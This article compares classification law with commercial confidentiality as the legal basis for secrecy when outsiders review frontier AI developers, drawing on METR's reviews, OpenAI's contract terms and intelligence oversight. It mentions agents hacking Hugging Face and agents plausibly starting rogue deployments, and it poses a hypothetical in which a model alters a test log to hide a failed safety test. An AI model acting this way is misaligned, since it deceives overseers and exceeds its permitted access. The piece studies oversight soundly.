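# Commercial confidentiality and state classification as the legal basis for secrecy in AI oversight

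## Two legal ways of binding an overseer to secrecy

Oversight of secret work depends on a small number of people who see what the public cannot and promise not to repeat most of it. This practice is older at intelligence agencies and recent at the companies that train the most capable AI models. The promise is much the same in both settings, but the law behind it differs. People who oversee intelligence agencies work under classification law, which governments back with criminal penalties, while people who examine AI companies from outside have mostly worked under private contracts, which the companies can enforce by suing.

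Developers are the companies that train frontier AI models, which are the most capable models of their day. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a few others. An outside reviewer is a person or organisation that examines a developer's models, records or safety claims without being its employee. A review panel is a standing group of outside reviewers with a mandate to examine one or more developers and report.

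### Why an overseer needs the secrets

In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Officials defended the programme as a tool against terrorist attacks. Outsiders could not test the claim because the evidence was classified. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency, had access to classified briefings and documents. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

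In a similar case in AI, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a report in August 2026 on the risks of its own systems, including the risk that AI would speed up the building of more powerful AI. It also gave a private version to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. METR spent about eleven weeks on that version, other internal data and staff interviews. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and also thought it plausible that those models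 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version could not have reached that second judgment with much confidence.

But readers cannot check it either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that the company removed a majority of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded in a post quoted by KSL that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them on the grounds that an account of exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

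That defence mixes two reasons for secrecy, and so does Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons can be sincere, but without seeing the removed text, an outsider cannot tell how much of a given redaction protects the public and how much protects the company.

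State oversight leaves the public in much the same position. The US Senate intelligence committee's full study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects ran to more than 6,000 pages. The committee released a redacted summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, and the rest stayed classified. In either setting, readers judge the reviewer instead of the evidence, asking who picked the reviewer and whether anyone would find out if the reviewer had kept quiet about something important. The answers depend largely on the legal basis of the secrecy.

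### Classified files, cleared staff and criminal law

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as damaging to national security if disclosed. A security clearance is a government's decision to trust a person with such information, usually after investigating their background.

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, after a Senate inquiry exposed abuses by the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Congress has since required the president by law to keep the intelligence committees of both chambers informed of intelligence activities. Senators on the committee can see classified material because of their office. Their staff need clearances and risk prosecution if they pass classified information to outsiders.

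The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an executive branch body that examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. The president fills its five seats with the Senate's consent. Congress gave the board a legal right to the records it needs from federal agencies, and its members and staff hold security clearances.

An intelligence agency therefore does not choose its overseers, and it cannot lawfully end their mandate because it dislikes their findings. The executive branch still keeps a good deal of control, since its officials decide what to classify and, for the most part, who receives a clearance, and the president nominates the board's members. A legal mandate makes an overseer harder to shut out but not fully independent.

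### Contracts, trade secrets and the developer's consent

No comparable body has had a general mandate to inspect AI developers. Small research organisations have done most of this work, and METR is the most prominent of them. Redwood Research, another nonprofit, studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they work against their developers. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, which means pursuing their own goals while hiding this from the people who train them.

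A reviewer's access begins with the developer's consent to a review. This consent usually comes with a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to disclose it. Some of the information the NDA covers will be trade secrets, which have economic value because they are not generally known and which their owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A reviewer who breaks the contract can expect a civil lawsuit, and deliberate theft of trade secrets can also be a crime.

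The arrangements vary a good deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor then investigated the agents' behaviour and described it in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months from November, under rules that limit what they can see. Apollo said that being allowed to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public was an essential part of the deal. OpenAI also chose METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the programme, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

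Most of METR's evaluations have depended on the developer's consent. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR evaluations since March 2023 and marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three had no company involvement, and all three concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which release their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. METR therefore needed no permission to evaluate these models, but it also received no internal information, which a reviewer can get only with the developer's consent.

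Reviewers who accept secrets have had to build many of the safeguards that a government provides for its cleared staff. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, and prefixes documents and chat channels with the level. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, and only the researchers working on that evaluation can see the model's output. METR checks backgrounds and references during hiring, and new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. Its staff guidance warns against confirming that METR lacks access to something, because after one truthful "no", people could take a later refusal to answer as a "yes". Intelligence agencies neither confirm nor deny for the same reason.

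The resemblance does not extend to enforcement. METR decides the levels and vets its own people, and a breach of its policy is not in itself an offence. The policy relies on the contract with the developer and on the fact that a reviewer who leaks is unlikely to be invited back.

### From informal pilots to embedded reviewers

Early AI review was limited. In early 2023 the team that later became METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. Outsiders came to call this an audit, but METR later published a correction asking people not to regard it as having audited either model.

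METR called the exercises informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and denied that they had provided meaningful oversight. All of the work was under NDA, and the team had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release. The team's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's account, which METR quoted, the testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version had improvements, such as a longer context length, that were relevant to weaknesses the testers had found in earlier versions.

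So the first well-known outside review of a frontier model gave the public no assurance that the reviewers themselves would vouch for. By October 2026 the situation was quite different, at least for METR. Six of its employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the company's statement that it cannot veto their findings on risks. Anthropic agreed to this voluntarily. Reuters had reported that in earlier talks both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

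Outside reviewers differ in how they are funded. Donors fund METR, which has taken no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access that they provide. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Readers who have to take both reviewers' conclusions on trust have reason to treat them differently.

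The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its staff are civil servants who work under official-secrets law. In this they resemble intelligence overseers, but the institute has tested unreleased models by agreement with developers, much as the private reviewers have. The institute and Apollo each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). State employment changed the consequences the institute's staff would face for a leak, but it did not get them more time with the model. The institute also has ties to the private reviewers, as both a partner and a funder of METR.

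Outside review of developers has so far depended mostly on their agreement. Charnock and colleagues note that companies often undertake external assessments that no law requires. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies promised in September 2026 to use independent outside auditors or evaluators, is also voluntary. Legislators are now beginning to impose legal duties. The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models by statute, and developers can follow an official code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues criticise it for not explaining what that means in practice. Legislators who require reviews can also place a duty of secrecy on whoever receives information in them. This duty, called statutory confidentiality, is a third option alongside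 classification and contract.

### Five questions for comparing the two systems

A secrecy contract can be negotiated, while an official who wants a clearance has to accept the government's terms as they stand. The parties to a contract can agree to almost any term, including a reviewer's right to tell the public what the developer removed. A contract may still be the weaker basis in other respects, because one side can refuse to sign it and breaking it does not normally carry a prison sentence.

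Government officials mark information as classified under published rules, whereas a developer makes the first claim about what is confidential in its own information, and an NDA can cover much more than trade secrets. Disputes over what is confidential are hard to avoid, because the details that a company regards as its crucial intellectual property may be the ones that bear on a model's risks, as a person familiar with the 2026 negotiations told Reuters in a story carried by NDTV.

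Intelligence overseers have access through a legal mandate and, in most cases, a clearance, whereas AI reviewers have access through the developer's consent, which the developer may be able to withdraw. In the worst case, the developer has the right to leave a review partway through and nobody tells the public.

Commercial confidentiality and state classification both use prepublication review, a duty to submit a text for approval before publishing it. A person may owe this duty to a developer or to a government. The overseer can soften the effect with a redaction statement, which tells the public whether the withheld material mattered to the conclusions. METR did this in its notice about the Anthropic evidence, warning readers how much was missing although they could not see the evidence itself.

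Someone who leaks classified information may go to prison, while someone who breaks an NDA may owe damages and will probably lose access, which could nearly ruin a small organisation that depends on that access. The heavier legal threat does not necessarily prevent more leaks; that is an empirical question.

If a reviewer finds something alarming and the organisation under review does nothing, it matters whom else the reviewer may tell. A cleared official can take certain concerns to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees, who are entitled to hear them. The team that tested GPT-4 in 2023 had no right to take its findings to anyone outside the companies.

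## What counts as secret, and who decides

Government officials and AI developers use the word "confidential" differently. In the US government, it is the lowest of three levels of classified information, and published rules limit when an official may apply it. A developer's contract with an outside reviewer sets its own definition, which can cover nearly everything the reviewer learns.

### The tests for a state secret

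President Barack Obama issued Executive Order 13526 in December 2009 and signed the Reducing Over-Classification Act in October 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order still governed classification in August 2025, when the president received the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises the classification system.

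Congress has left nearly all classification rules to the president. The main exception is nuclear weapons information, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), Lauren Harper argues that leaving secrecy to executive discretion has produced too many secrets, with too few chances for courts and Congress to check them.

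Under section 1.1 of the order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold.

The official must have "original classification authority", the power to decide for the first time that something is secret. The president and vice president have it, as do agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and they can delegate it in writing. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal year 2024. Delegates must train every year, including on how to avoid overclassification, and are supposed to lose the power if they do not. When the oversight office inspected five agencies that year, four could not prove that all their delegates had completed the training.

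The government must also own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. This condition matters most for AI because a developer's private research falls outside the order unless the government gains some form of control over it.

To be classified, information must fall into at least one of eight categories. These include military plans, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations and weapons of mass destruction. Broader categories cover scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. Basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security cannot be classified.

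Finally, the official must determine that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected damage sets the level:

| Level | Expected result of disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

Under Obama's order, officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify information should not classify it, and those in doubt between two levels should choose the lower one. But the order gives nobody a right to enforce this in court. Harper thinks the phrase "damage to the national security" is too vague to restrain anyone, and proposes that Congress have a task force define it strictly. She notes that the CIA often insists on keeping a document secret after the State Department has approved its release.

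Most people who mark documents as classified never apply these tests. Anyone with a clearance who summarises or reproduces classified material must carry the original marking over to the new document, which is called derivative classification. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. The oversight office then stopped publishing the counts because the agencies' data were poor.

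Classification is supposed to end. The original classifier must set a date or event for declassification, normally within ten years and at most 25, and the document must show the classifier's name or identifier and a concise reason for classifying it. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtains an exemption, which can extend classification to 50 years, and in some cases to 75 or longer. A leak does not end classification, so cleared officials must keep treating a document as secret even after a newspaper has printed it.

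### Section 1.7 and the evidence on overclassification

Section 1.7 of the order forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. They also may not do so to delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security.

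The order also says that authorised holders who believe in good faith that a classification is improper are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, without retribution, before an impartial official or panel. If they lose, they can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order. Officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently misclassify information face the same administrative sanctions as those who disclose secrets, from a reprimand to removal. Leakers may also go to prison, but the order has no equivalent penalty for misclassification.

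Section 1.7 is a serious restraint on paper, but it depends on the official's purpose, which is hard to prove. An official who wants to hide a blunder in a surveillance programme can usually cite a genuine category, such as intelligence methods, and describe real damage that disclosure could cause. The reason recorded on the document would be lawful. Information can also be both embarrassing and dangerous to release, and section 1.7 does not require officials to release it just because secrecy suits them.

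Official bodies have reported much more on excessive secrecy than on the motives for it. Michael Thomas, the director of the oversight office, wrote to the president in 2025 of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification" that erode public trust and put national security at risk. Nearly three decades earlier, the bipartisan Moynihan Commission found a culture of secrecy so entrenched in the executive branch that the commission wanted Congress to write the rules itself. Harper says Congress largely ignored the recommendation. If both assessments are right, the system has changed little since the 1990s, although neither includes a count of secrets kept to hide misconduct.

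The inspections show how an official might misclassify without any bad motive. Agencies write guides that tell their staff what to classify, and the Information Security Oversight Office found fault with eight of the nine guides it examined in fiscal 2024. Three did not give specific reasons for classification or left too much of the decision to the reader. At one agency, the training for people who apply derivative markings lacked some of the required material on section 1.7, so they may not have known exactly what that section bans. Inspectors also found errors or discrepancies in 34% of 161 classified documents, but the most common fault was a missing list of sources, which has no bearing on whether the document should have been secret.

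Appeals provide a more direct check, though they cover few documents. In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel ruled on 14 requests for declassification covering 33 documents. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agencies on the other seven. One set of records, about US involvement in Laos in 1961, went from entirely classified to entirely public. So agencies had withheld much that the panel saw no reason to keep secret. But the rate does not apply to classified documents in general, because requesters choose which documents to pursue and old secrets lose their sensitivity. A document released today may also have deserved its classification in 1961.

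The panel had about 1,200 appeals waiting and decided or closed 58 that year. At that pace, the existing queue would take about twenty years to clear. The Information Security Oversight Office announced new procedures for the panel in 2026.

Insiders barely used section 1.8 of the order to challenge classification decisions in fiscal 2024. The panel received one challenge that year, from someone at the National Security Agency. It upheld the agency's decision but told the agency to mark more precisely which parts were classified. Other challenges may have ended within agencies, so the panel's count may be incomplete. Still, one is a very small number for a system that made tens of millions of classification decisions a year at the last count.

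An official commission may be unable to get its own records declassified. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes two sets of records from the commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001. One is a 7,000-word summary of intelligence that the president received before the attacks, and the other contains seventeen interview transcripts, including those of the president and vice president. Both were still classified more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes. The board advises the president and Congress but cannot release the records.

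The executive branch makes the final decision. Under the order, an agency head has discretion to release properly classified information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Agency heads who lose before the appeals panel can appeal to the president. In a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge can examine whether a record is properly classified but usually defers to the agency.

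Discretion can also lead to too much disclosure. In *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported a former official's warning that careless use of this power could expose cyber capabilities, damage foreign relationships and get people killed. An overseer therefore cannot count on the rules to protect dangerous secrets or to release embarrassing ones.

The tests in Executive Order 13526 limit what officials can classify, but officials can also keep some unclassified information from the public. "Controlled unclassified information" is material that officials must safeguard under another law, regulation or government-wide policy, and it includes certain proprietary business information. In 2026 the Pentagon sought power to withhold such material from people who request it under public-access laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power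 to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*.

### Trade secrets, which nobody has to approve

Under 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), any form of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information is a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily find it out by proper means.

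Model weights, training methods and unpublished research results can all fit this definition. So can knowledge of failures, which lawyers call negative know-how. For example, if a developer spends heavily on a training method that turns out to make models deceptive, a competitor would save money by knowing this.

No official approves a company's claim that information is a trade secret. An inventor who wants a patent has to persuade an examiner and publish the invention, whereas a company acquires a trade secret by having valuable information and guarding it. The company does not have to mark the information, register it or name the person who decided it was secret. A court may rule that the information never met the definition, but only if a dispute reaches it. In the meantime, a reviewer has to decide how much to risk by disagreeing with the company.

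Companies cite NDAs as evidence that they took reasonable measures to keep information secret, so a reviewer who signs one strengthens the claim that the information is a trade secret. Trade secret protection lasts as long as the information remains valuable and is not generally known, which could be forever. Publication can end that protection, which gives a developer a strong reason to stop disclosure before it happens. A classified document, by contrast, remains classified after a leak.

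The definition of a trade secret has no equivalent of section 1.7. That section forbids classifying information to restrain competition, whereas companies usually keep trade secrets to gain an advantage over competitors. It is less clear whether an embarrassing test result can be a trade secret. A developer might argue that the result has economic value because a rival could use it to win customers. A reviewer could answer that this value comes from the customers' ignorance, not from any know-how the rival could use. The reviewer's answer would probably carry more weight in court, but the statute's wording does not settle the question, and few reviewers could afford to litigate it.

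Trade secret law covers only information that meets its statutory definition, but two parties can agree to keep almost anything confidential, including information with no economic value. When a reviewer has signed an NDA, the company can therefore rely on the contract's definition and rarely needs to argue about the statutory one.

### What OpenAI's contracts cover

In November 2025, OpenAI published some of the terms of its agreements with third parties that assess models before release. They appear in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which describes them as illustrative excerpts. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, since one of the excerpts makes the terms confidential.

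That excerpt defines "Confidential Information" in three parts. The broadest covers any information about OpenAI and its business, finances, products, customers, suppliers, technology or research that the company discloses to the reviewer or that the reviewer gains access to while doing the work. The other two are the "Supplier Work Product" (the reviewer is the supplier) and the terms and conditions of the agreement. A separate excerpt, on research publications, adds OpenAI's unreleased models and their outputs, including any work product the reviewer created or discovered by using them.

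The reviewer's own findings are therefore confidential as soon as the reviewer makes them. Nobody has to decide that they are valuable, mark them as confidential or describe the harm that disclosure would do. The government makes a comparable claim on information that someone produces for it, but an official still has to apply the other tests before classifying it. The publication excerpt also requires the reviewer to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing.

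Anyone can read Executive Order 13526 to learn what rules bind a cleared overseer, but the terms of this contract are secret, so a reviewer would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers which rules had shaped a report. This helps to explain why Apollo Research insisted on being able to describe the conditions of its later work at the company.

The definition excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the reviewer, information the reviewer can show it already rightfully had without restriction, and information it rightfully receives from a third party who is free to share it. These exceptions are common, and they keep a reviewer from having to protect knowledge that did not come from the developer. None of them exempts information because it is embarrassing, reveals a breach of law or bears on public safety.

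Another, more generous excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. It also exempts research results from publicly available versions of OpenAI's technology and information that the reviewer developed independently, through people with no access to the company's proprietary information. The reviewer may make disclosures that a law or court order requires, which would not include a voluntary warning to the public, but must try to limit them and let the company take part in the proceeding.

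The excerpts come from different agreements, one referring to a "Supplier" and the other to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", so they do not form a single set of rights. The excerpt that defines the reviewer's work product as confidential contains no time limit, and the appendix does not show that the two-year limit applies to reviewers bound by it.

For those who do have it, the limit compares well with the ten years that is normal for a state secret. But a frontier model may be out of use within two years, and by then a warning about it would have little practical value. The exception for trade secrets also leaves the reviewer with an old difficulty, because the company still makes the first claim about what counts as a trade secret.

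### Public policy as a limit on NDAs

Contract law has a limit like section 1.7. US courts can refuse to enforce a promise when a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcement. This is the test in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute. Courts look for the policy in legislation and earlier decisions, and consider how serious any misconduct was and how directly the promise relates to it.

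*Lachman v. Sperry-Sun Well Surveying Company*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1972, involved a technical expert in a position much like that of an outside AI reviewer. The operators of an oil well paid Sperry-Sun to survey it, and Sperry-Sun promised to keep the results confidential. It found that the well strayed beneath a neighbour's land and told the neighbour. The operators sued for breach of contract, but the court refused to enforce the promise because doing so would have undermined the public policy of encouraging people to disclose crimes.

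The protection has limits. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso, a former employee who suspected fraud against the government, had copied nearly eleven gigabytes of company data and argued that public policy excused her breach of her confidentiality agreement. The appeals court saw some merit in an exception for people exposing fraud but did not adopt one, because she could not justify taking so much. A reviewer who discloses one finding to the person it harms is in a much better position than one who publishes a developer's files.

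The doctrine covers part of what section 1.7 covers, mainly secrets that conceal a crime or a serious legal wrong. It does little about inefficiency, error or embarrassment, which section 1.7 also names. There is no general public policy against companies keeping their mistakes private, and it would be odd if there were, since the law lets most businesses do so every day. AI developers may be different because of the harm their mistakes could cause, but a judge would probably want legislation to recognize that difference before relying on it.

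The timing is also worse for the reviewer. Section 1.7 binds the official at the moment of classification, and a cleared person can challenge the marking while keeping the information secret. A reviewer normally has to disclose first and raise public policy as a defence when the developer sues, or pay to ask a court for a ruling in advance. A reviewer who wrongly expects that defence to succeed owes damages, so the doctrine may protect few reviewers, even if it would have protected many of those who kept quiet.

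The contract system's one advantage here is a more independent decision-maker. If a dispute ever reaches court, the judge works for neither side, and the developer cannot overrule the decision. A cleared official who challenges a classification appeals to a panel of agency representatives, and the president can overrule the panel. The classification system, however, has the better rule against secrecy for bad reasons.

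### A concealed test failure under both systems

Suppose a reviewer testing an unreleased model reads its reasoning traces, the working text it produces before an answer, and finds that it failed a safety test and then altered the log to show a pass. This method of discovery is realistic, since OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to such traces in their work on GPT-5 so that they could look for scheming and deliberate underperformance.

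When a private organisation tests a private developer's model, officials normally cannot classify the findings, however alarming, under Executive Order 13526, because the government did not commission them and does not own or control them.

The result changes if the Defense Department commissioned the model. An official with original classification authority could classify the finding as concerning vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems relating to national security, and could explain that disclosure would do damage because an adversary might learn how to make the model deceive its operators. The official could not lawfully classify the finding to hide the department's carelessness or spare it embarrassment.

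A careful official would also separate the method that triggered the deception, which might deserve protection, from the fact that the model had hidden a failure, which might not. The order requires markings that show which portions of a document are classified, and encourages officials to put the classified part in a separate addendum where practicable. If the official classified both, the reviewer could challenge the marking, and the secrecy would normally end within ten years.

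The reviewer would have less discretion if the test itself were already classified. A June 2026 executive order on AI provides for a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of frontier models (Hickok 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). A reviewer who described a test from that benchmark would have to give the description the same classification, without anyone deciding again whether the public should know of the failure.

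Under the terms in OpenAI's excerpts, the private reviewer would have to treat the altered log as confidential because it is an output of an unreleased model, the analysis because it is the reviewer's work product, and the reasoning traces because they are information about the company's technology. Reporting the failure without the method would not help, because the bare fact of the failure is just as confidential. The reviewer could tell OpenAI, but the published terms include no internal procedure comparable to section 1.8 for disputing whether the finding should be confidential.

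A public-policy defence would depend on the surrounding facts, because a developer does not commit a crime merely because its model deceives testers. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, might help the reviewer because it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only where this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. A model that altered the log of an ordinary test might qualify, but one that did so in a test designed to elicit such deception would not. The reviewer would have a much stronger case if the developer learned of the failure and then told customers or regulators that the model had passed. The NDA would then hide a possible fraud, much as Sperry-Sun's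 promise would have hidden a theft of oil.

Releasing the model would not necessarily end the finding's confidentiality either. The publication excerpt counts unreleased "versions and snapshots" as non-public models, and the agreement with the two-year limit lifts confidentiality only for results from the version that the company made generally available. Developers often keep training a model after reviewers have tested it. METR never had the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released, and under terms like these, a reviewer in that position could have to keep its evidence about an earlier version confidential even after the public began using the released model.

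## Who grants access, and who can withdraw it

Reviewers can't publish or leak secrets they never see, so whoever controls their access also controls much of what they can disclose. A legal right of access is usually more secure than a developer's invitation, but presidents have several ways to keep overseers out, and developers have sometimes expanded access after reviewers complained.

### The right to be informed

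The National Security Act of 1947, as later amended, requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. Agency heads must also give either committee any information it requests about those activities. Officials may not cite the Act as authority to withhold information on the ground that telling the committees would be an unauthorised disclosure.

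The committees' right to information has gaps. Agency heads must inform them only so far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, a phrase that is open to interpretation. In extraordinary circumstances the president can report a covert action to just eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on the two committees. The Act sets no penalty for an official who tells the committees too little, so Congress has to use subpoenas, budgets and the Senate's votes on nominees to press for more.

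President George W. Bush's administration told only a handful of congressional leaders about the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of Americans' international communications, which began in 2001. The Congressional Research Service later doubted that the law allowed such restricted briefings for a programme that was not a covert action. Senator Jay Rockefeller, vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter in 2003 that he could not fully evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he could not consult his staff. Most members of the House and Senate intelligence committees learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

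Even overseers with a full right of access may have to work in the agency's building and on its computers. When Senate Intelligence Committee staff studied the CIA's interrogation programme, the agency supplied the documents on a computer network at a site it controlled in Virginia. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, said that in 2010 the CIA removed about 920 documents or pages that her staff had already been able to see. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly entered the committee's part of the network, and the CIA's director apologised. The CIA could obstruct the study but had no power to exclude the staff permanently, and the committee finished it.

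Congress gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board the power to obtain agencies' records, interview federal employees, and ask the attorney general to subpoena people outside the executive branch. If an agency unreasonably refuses a request, the board reports the refusal to the agency's head, who must then provide access. Agencies must help the board's members and staff get security clearances quickly. In December 2015, Congress excluded covert actions from the board's right of access.

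### How presidents have kept overseers out

A right to see classified records is of little use to an investigator who cannot get a clearance, and the executive branch decides who gets one. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base in Washington State after the Navy refused him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and a drinking problem. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its procedures but could not decide whether the refusal was right. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that the president's authority over clearances comes primarily from the Constitution and would exist without any statute.

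Blackmun added that courts are reluctant to interfere "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", and lawyers still disagree about how much power Congress has to do so. Some constitutional claims have succeeded. In December 2025 a federal judge barred the government from carrying out the president's summary revocation of the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. But an investigator whom an agency turns down through its ordinary process has almost nowhere to appeal outside the executive branch.

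In January 2006, the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, began asking for security clearances. It needed them to examine whether those lawyers had behaved properly in approving the warrantless surveillance programme. After repeated requests, the office's head, H. Marshall Jarrett, told Representative Maurice Hinchey in May that the government had refused the clearances and that he had closed the inquiry. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later told the Senate that President Bush had made the decision himself. Jarrett had pointed out in a memo that the department had promptly cleared the team investigating who leaked the programme to the press.

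The refusal lasted eighteen months. In November 2007, soon after Michael Mukasey replaced Gonzales, the investigators received their clearances and Jarrett reopened the inquiry. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of the agencies involved to review the programme, and they published an unclassified report the following year. Bush could delay one inquiry but could not hide the delay, because Jarrett was free to write to Hinchey, a member of Congress, that he had stopped and why, and Hinchey made the letter public.

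Presidents can also leave an overseer without enough members to function. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had no members from early 2008, after Congress rebuilt it as an independent agency, until August 2012. In January 2025 President Donald Trump removed its three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. That left one member, two short of a quorum. The board kept its legal right to records but had too few members to exercise it.

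Felten and LeBlanc sued over their removal. The board's statute does not expressly limit removal, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that its design implied a limit, since members whom the president could fire at will could hardly oversee his agencies independently. He ordered the government to let the two men return. The government appealed, the appeals court in Washington suspended the order, and the board had no quorum for the rest of 2025. Felten and LeBlanc had a harder case than officials whom Congress had expressly protected from removal, and even express protection was in doubt because the administration was challenging it in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court heard in December 2025.

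These episodes were all disputes over an existing mandate. A developer can usually keep a reviewer out without a dispute by declining to sign or renew an agreement.

### Four developers and a silent exit

In early 2026 METR persuaded Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to let it assess, in a single review, whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that May.

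Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw reasoning traces. The developers also shared non-public information about what their models could do, how their staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public details METR could repeat, and METR wrote a single public report. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop them.

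The developers had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. Publishing without their approval was a gain for METR, but the arrangement did not extend to its other work. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the GPT-5.6 Sol model, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post.

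Until a developer approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without the public knowing. A company could therefore read what METR had written about it in private and leave if it disliked it. The published report names four companies, but readers cannot tell from that list whether a fifth had started. If developers with worse results were more likely to leave, the group that remained would look safer than the group that started. Four of the leading American developers stayed, so the effect on this report was probably small, but the same terms would have applied if two of them had left.

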